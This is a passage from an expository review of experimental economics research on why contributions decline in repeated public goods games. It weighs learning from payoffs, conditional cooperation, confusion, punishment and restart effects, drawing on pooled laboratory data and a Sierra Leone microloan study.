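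This pattern is equally consistent with belief-based learning by players with short memories. A player who expects the partner to repeat the last action will choose the same reply as a player who regrets not having chosen it in the previous round. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins favour the belief-based explanation. They reject classical fictitious play, in which all past rounds count equally, and find more support for a noisy form with a relatively short memory.

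The data of Cason and colleagues fit neither explanation well. In their fitted model, players gave almost no weight to the payoffs of actions they had not chosen. Both fictitious play and learning direction theory depend on those payoffs, so this result favors reinforcement learning. Yet beliefs had some influence. In the unstable game, players chose Dumb 41% of the time when it was the best reply to their own stated beliefs and 26% of the time when it was not. The stated beliefs of 92 of the 144 participants also best fitted a long-memory rule that gives every past round equal weight.

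To tell whether players act on regret or on beliefs, an experimenter would need rounds in which the opponent's last action differs from the earlier ones. For example, an opponent in rock-paper-scissors might play rock nine times in a row and then scissors. A player who reacts to the missed payoff will choose rock next, since it would have beaten scissors. A player who forms beliefs from all ten rounds will still expect rock and choose paper.

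## Pooled data on public goods games and rival explanations

A single experiment usually compares a few values of R or a few group sizes. Burton-Chellew and West collected results that others had published to see how the decline in contributions varies over a much wider range of games. They searched a database of journal articles in 2014 and 2017, and followed up references. They kept games in which all players had the same budget and the same R, played at least five rounds, and could not talk to, punish or reward each other, so they could use only the control condition from many recent studies. This left 237 games with R below 1, from 129 studies. Groups had 2 to 100 players, and R ranged from 0.02 to 0.8.

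### Why a larger R should slow learning

Burton-Chellew and West favour the confusion explanation, in which people gradually learn from their own payoffs that contributing costs them money. They learn faster when their own contribution has a clearer effect on their payoff. In a group of four with 10 tokens each and R = 0.4, a player who contributes everything loses 6 tokens, while the other three can raise that player's payoff by as much as 12. The player's own choice therefore accounts for 6 of the 18 tokens by which the payoff can vary, or a third. At R = 0.75, the player loses only 2.5 tokens and the others can add as much as 22.5, so the player's share of the variation falls to a tenth.

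Burton-Chellew and West call this share the player's influence. With n players and R below 1,

influence = (1 − R) / ((1 − R) + R × (n − 1))

This measure assumes that the others might all go from contributing nothing to contributing everything, which rarely happens. Burton-Chellew and West therefore also simulated a player who tries 11 contributions, from nothing to everything, while the others contribute at random. They measured the correlation between the player's contributions and payoffs, which is roughly

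−(1 − R) / √((1 − R)² + (n − 1) × R²)

At −1, every increase in the contribution visibly lowers the payoff. Near zero, the player can learn very little from a few rounds.

| Group size | R | Influence | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 44% | −0.80 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 10% | −0.19 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | −0.41 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 6% | −0.35 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 45% | −0.98 |

Isaac and colleagues found that contributions in groups of 40 decayed as they do in small groups only when R was 0.03. The last row helps to explain this, because a player in a group of 40 with that R has almost the same influence as a player in a group of four with R = 0.3.

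### The 237 games

Burton-Chellew and West compared their explanation with several in which people contribute because they care about others.

| What drives contributions | What should slow the decline |
|---|---|
| Learning from one's own payoffs | A larger R and a larger group |
| Dislike of unequal contributions or earnings | Neither |
| Dislike of earnings gaps that are large relative to average earnings | A larger multiplier (R × n) |
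| Wish to preserve a valuable public good | A larger R, group, multiplier or total benefit to others, depending on what people value |

Contributions fell more slowly when R was larger and when groups were larger. Influence predicted the rate of decline better than R and group size did as separate variables, and the simulated correlation predicted it better still. When the correlation was 0.1 weaker, contributions fell about 0.25 percentage points a round more slowly (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). For groups of four, raising R from 0.4 to 0.75 should therefore slow the decline by a little over 1 point a round, about half the average decline of 2.4 points.

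The experiment by van den Berg and colleagues was published after the search ended, so it can be used to check the formula. For their groups of three, the formula gives correlations of −0.77 at the lowest R and −0.14 at the highest. Given those correlations, contributions should have fallen 1.6 points a round faster at the lowest R than at the highest, and they did. A match this close in one experiment is partly luck, and the gap in the first round remains unexplained.

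Burton-Chellew and West controlled for the length of the game, whether players knew which round was the last, whether groups stayed together, and what feedback players received. Their conclusions stayed the same without these controls, and also when they excluded 20 studies that had problems such as experienced players. They then searched for a better rival explanation by trying all 14 combinations of R, group size and round. In the best combination, R and group size each affected the rate of decline, as their own explanation predicts.

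Still, the data separate learning from concern for others less clearly than the statistics suggest. A contributed token gives the other players R × (n − 1) in total, an expression that also appears in the formula for influence. People who care about this total should therefore keep contributing in much the same games where learning is hard. None of the rival models fit nearly as well as the learning model, but the one based on total benefit assumed that concern grows in proportion to that benefit. Under this assumption, the effect is about 25 times as large in a group of 100 with R = 0.3 as in a group of four with R = 0.4, and few people's generosity would increase that much.

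The prediction that people who dislike inequality should ignore R is also doubtful. Burton-Chellew and West assume that the share of conditional cooperators, who give if others do, is the same in every game. In the best-known model of such people, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a person loses β for every token by which they are ahead of the others on average. If everyone else contributes fully, someone who holds back a token gains 1 − R and ends up one token ahead of everyone. This person therefore contributes only if β is at least 1 − R, which is 0.6 at R = 0.4 but only 0.25 at R = 0.75. More people should match others' contributions when R is high, which could slow the decline without any learning. However, the condition does not depend on group size, so this account, like the error-cost explanation, does not explain why contributions decline more slowly in larger groups.

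Two other results are harder to attribute to generosity. Burton-Chellew and West found ten further games with R above 1, where full contributions are best for everyone. People began by contributing only 66% in these games, and their contributions rose faster when they had more influence. In 27 of the 237 games, players saw what each groupmate contributed and earned, so they could see that those who gave less earned more. Influence made no significant difference in those games, and contributions generally fell faster when players had this information. People who already understood the game would have learned nothing from this information, although seeing everyone's earnings may also make people more competitive.

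The data are averages for whole groups or treatments, so they can show how the decline varies across designs but not what rule any one person follows. If the average falls from 50% to 30%, everyone may have gradually reduced their contributions, or two in five contributors may have stopped altogether. A clearer link between contributions and payoffs would also help people who learn by classical reinforcement, so the pattern supports learning from payoffs in general, not directional learning in particular. The data also cannot show where play would settle after hundreds of rounds, because most games were short and Burton-Chellew and West fitted straight lines, which never level off. On their account, a high R slows convergence but does not cause a persistent deviation.

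Group size has the opposite effect when each player's action affects the others' payoffs less as the group grows. Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, had people play prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two to nine. Players could change their action at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after a minute on average. Every group size had the same payoffs for full cooperation, full defection and deviation by a single player. Cooperation fell as groups grew, which Martinez-Martinez and Normann attribute to the greater risk of relying on more people.

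Learning from payoffs could have the same effect. In the basic version of their game, defecting always earns a player 4 points more than cooperating, and the other players together can raise that player's payoff by up to 8 points, whatever the group size. With more partners, their choices average out, so if everyone chose at random, the correlation between cooperating and payoff would strengthen from −0.45 in pairs to −0.82 in groups of nine. Defection should therefore be easier to learn in larger groups.

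Cooperation also fell sharply when players could choose any level between full cooperation and full defection. This counts somewhat against the idea that directional learners lead each other towards cooperation, because they need intermediate levels to adjust their choices gradually. But players who can move at any moment probably rarely move at the same time, and a player who reduces cooperation alone gains immediately.

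### Conditional cooperation

Many economists attribute the decline in contributions to disappointment. Conditional cooperators start by giving, find that others give less than they expected, and cut back. Suppose everyone contributes 90% of the group's average in the previous round. If contributions start at 50% of the endowment, they fall to 19% by the tenth round, even though nobody has learned anything about their own payoffs.

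The best evidence comes from the strategy method, in which people state in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by their groupmates. Burton-Chellew and Guérin say that usually 50% to 55% of people are conditional cooperators and 20% to 30% give nothing whatever the others do. Directional learning cannot explain these answers, because people have no earlier round to react to when they give them.

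Wolff, in *Predicting Voluntary Contributions by ‘Revealed-Preference Nash-Equilibrium’*, treats the answers as best replies and looks for equilibria, in which every player gives what they want to give in response to the others. Across eight data sets, six of them from earlier studies, these equilibria predicted one-time contributions better than other models of social preferences did. On this view, people who contribute may be playing a Nash equilibrium given their actual preferences, and departing only from the equilibrium of a game in which everyone cares solely about money.

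Wolff also suggests why cooperation then declines. When several equilibria existed, only 36% of choices matched the one that was best for everyone, and other players aimed for an average or a pessimistic one. Players with such different aims would disappoint each other from the start of a repeated game.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment tests disappointment against learning as explanations for falling contributions by separating feedback about payoffs from feedback about others' contributions. The table shows the fall in contributions, in percentage points per round, over nine rounds in fixed groups of four with R = 0.4.

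| | Own payoff hidden | Own payoff shown |
|---|---|---|
| Others' contributions hidden | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Others' contributions shown | 1.9 | 3.4 |

Showing people their own payoffs clearly sped up the decline in contributions, even when they could have calculated those payoffs from the other information. This is strong evidence that payoffs matter in the ordinary game. Burton-Chellew and Guérin overstate their case when they call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible. The difference between declines of 1.0 and 1.9 points a round was not significant, but only 21 groups received no information, and the margin of error allows an effect of up to about 2.2 points a round. Contributions also fell by a point a round among people who received no information. They may have thought about the game for longer or reread the instructions, which no rule based on feedback can capture.

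Conditional cooperation may be partly a mistake. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked participants whether someone who wants to earn as much as possible should base their contribution on what others contribute, only a quarter correctly answered no. Someone who gets this wrong may match others' contributions out of self-interest. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) found that people become less inclined to cooperate conditionally as they gain experience, so changing beliefs about others cannot fully explain the decline in contributions.

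### Concern for others and confusion

Concern for others and confusion could each explain first-round contributions, which come before any learning. Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by replacing participants' groupmates with computers, which cannot benefit from a contribution.

Before their main game, Burton-Chellew and Guérin had participants make one decision with computers that they knew chose at random. Even so, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41% of the budget. When participants played with computers after the main game, the average was between 27% and 35%, depending on what they had seen. Disappointment with other people would not have changed how participants treated computers. However, Burton-Chellew and West accept that such tests cannot rule out an urge to help even a computer.

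Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained participants more thoroughly and found that they contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers. The researchers conclude that concern for others plays a crucial role. The money payoffs follow the same formula with either kind of partner, so a rule that uses only one's own payoffs does not explain the difference in contributions.

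Critics dispute how much confusion the training removed. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in the second experiment still gave the wrong answer to a question like the one above, about whether the best contribution depends on what others contribute. Some may have believed that their choice could influence others in the same round, which would be a selfish reason to give more to humans. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that without a comparison group that received ordinary instructions, nobody can tell what the training achieved.

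People's reports of whether they understand the game are a poor guide to whether they do. In the single-decision study by Struwe and colleagues, only 2.8% said they had not fully understood the task, and the choices did not look random. But someone with a specific but wrong idea of the game would also report understanding it and not choose at random. The debate has shown that many people misunderstand the incentives even after instruction, but not that those who do understand them are selfish. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked about motives, 54% said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, while 28% wanted to avoid unequal outcomes and 12% put the group's earnings first.

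### Punishment and communication

Contributions usually hold up better when players can pay to fine each other. Learning from payoffs explains part of this, because a player who cuts a contribution and is fined for it earns less and has reason to raise it again. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* develops this argument. People may respond to disapproval at first, but they should learn to ignore it once they find that it does not affect their payoffs. But learning from payoffs does not explain why anyone pays to fine someone, particularly in a last round or when they will not meet that person again.

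The effect of communication is harder for learning theories to explain. *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* reviews earlier experiments and notes that people cooperate at high levels when they can tell each other what they intend to do. Talking does not change the payoff from any choice, and it affects behaviour before players receive any feedback. Directional learning might help maintain cooperation that begins this way, but people must first have understood and believed what the others said.

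### The restart effect

If experimenters announce after the last round that the game will restart, contributions often jump and then decline again. In *Belief Heterogeneity and the Restart Effect in a Public Goods Game*, Chaudhuri (2018) had 188 students play 20 rounds in groups of four with R = 0.5, with surprise restarts before rounds 11 and 16. In groups that kept the same partners between restarts and were not asked about their expectations, average contributions rose from 22% to 68% at the first restart and from 53% to 73% at the second. When partners changed every round, neither jump was significant.

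A directional learner would not behave this way. Players receive no new payoff between rounds 10 and 11, so a player who has been learning to contribute less has no reason to contribute more, let alone so much more. Even if players took the restart as a sign that the game had changed and began experimenting again, people who chose at random would contribute about half of their budget, not 68%.

Chaudhuri attributes the increase in contributions after a restart to renewed optimism. People expected more from their groupmates after the restart, and those who had been most optimistic at the beginning accounted for most of the increase. But optimism should also raise contributions when partners change every round. The difference between fixed and changing partners suggests that people contribute after a restart partly to encourage others to do the same.

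*The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic* (Burton-Chellew, 2022) tested this directly. The jump in contributions after the restart disappeared when groupmates could not see contributions and so could not respond to them. It still occurred when people knowingly played with computers that copied human decisions. Burton-Chellew concludes that a mixture of strategy and mistaken beliefs about payoffs explains the effect without altruism. This is good evidence against reading the effect as generosity, but the effect remains a problem for directional learning, since people who contribute to influence others are looking ahead rather than reacting to their last payoff.

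Restarts also revive cooperation outside the laboratory. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group, usually of five people, repaid a joint loan in monthly instalments, and all members lost access to credit if the group did not repay in full. Among groups that took another loan, the share of each instalment paid within 30 days fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month, then rose by 4.2 points at the start of the next loan. Repayments then declined again, faster after each new loan.

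Sabin and colleagues argue that learning cannot be the main cause, because people who had learned not to pay would not start paying again under the same rules with largely the same partners. In interviews, borrowers described members who had become "relaxed" or "tired of paying". Sabin and colleagues conclude that motivation wears out and that a new loan, which comes with a reminder of each member's responsibilities, temporarily restores it.

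Sabin and colleagues' case against learning is persuasive for the rebounds but weaker for the declines. In 91% of the groups covered by the interviews, at least one member had paid less than their share. A member who pays late and sees the others make up the difference gains from it, and a directional learner would go further next time. The incentives also differ from those in an ordinary public goods game, because paying nothing is not a dominant strategy when one member's payment can decide whether the whole group keeps its access to credit. Sabin and colleagues attribute the faster decline after each new loan to borrowers getting used to the reminders, but borrowers may also have been learning how much they could leave the others to pay.
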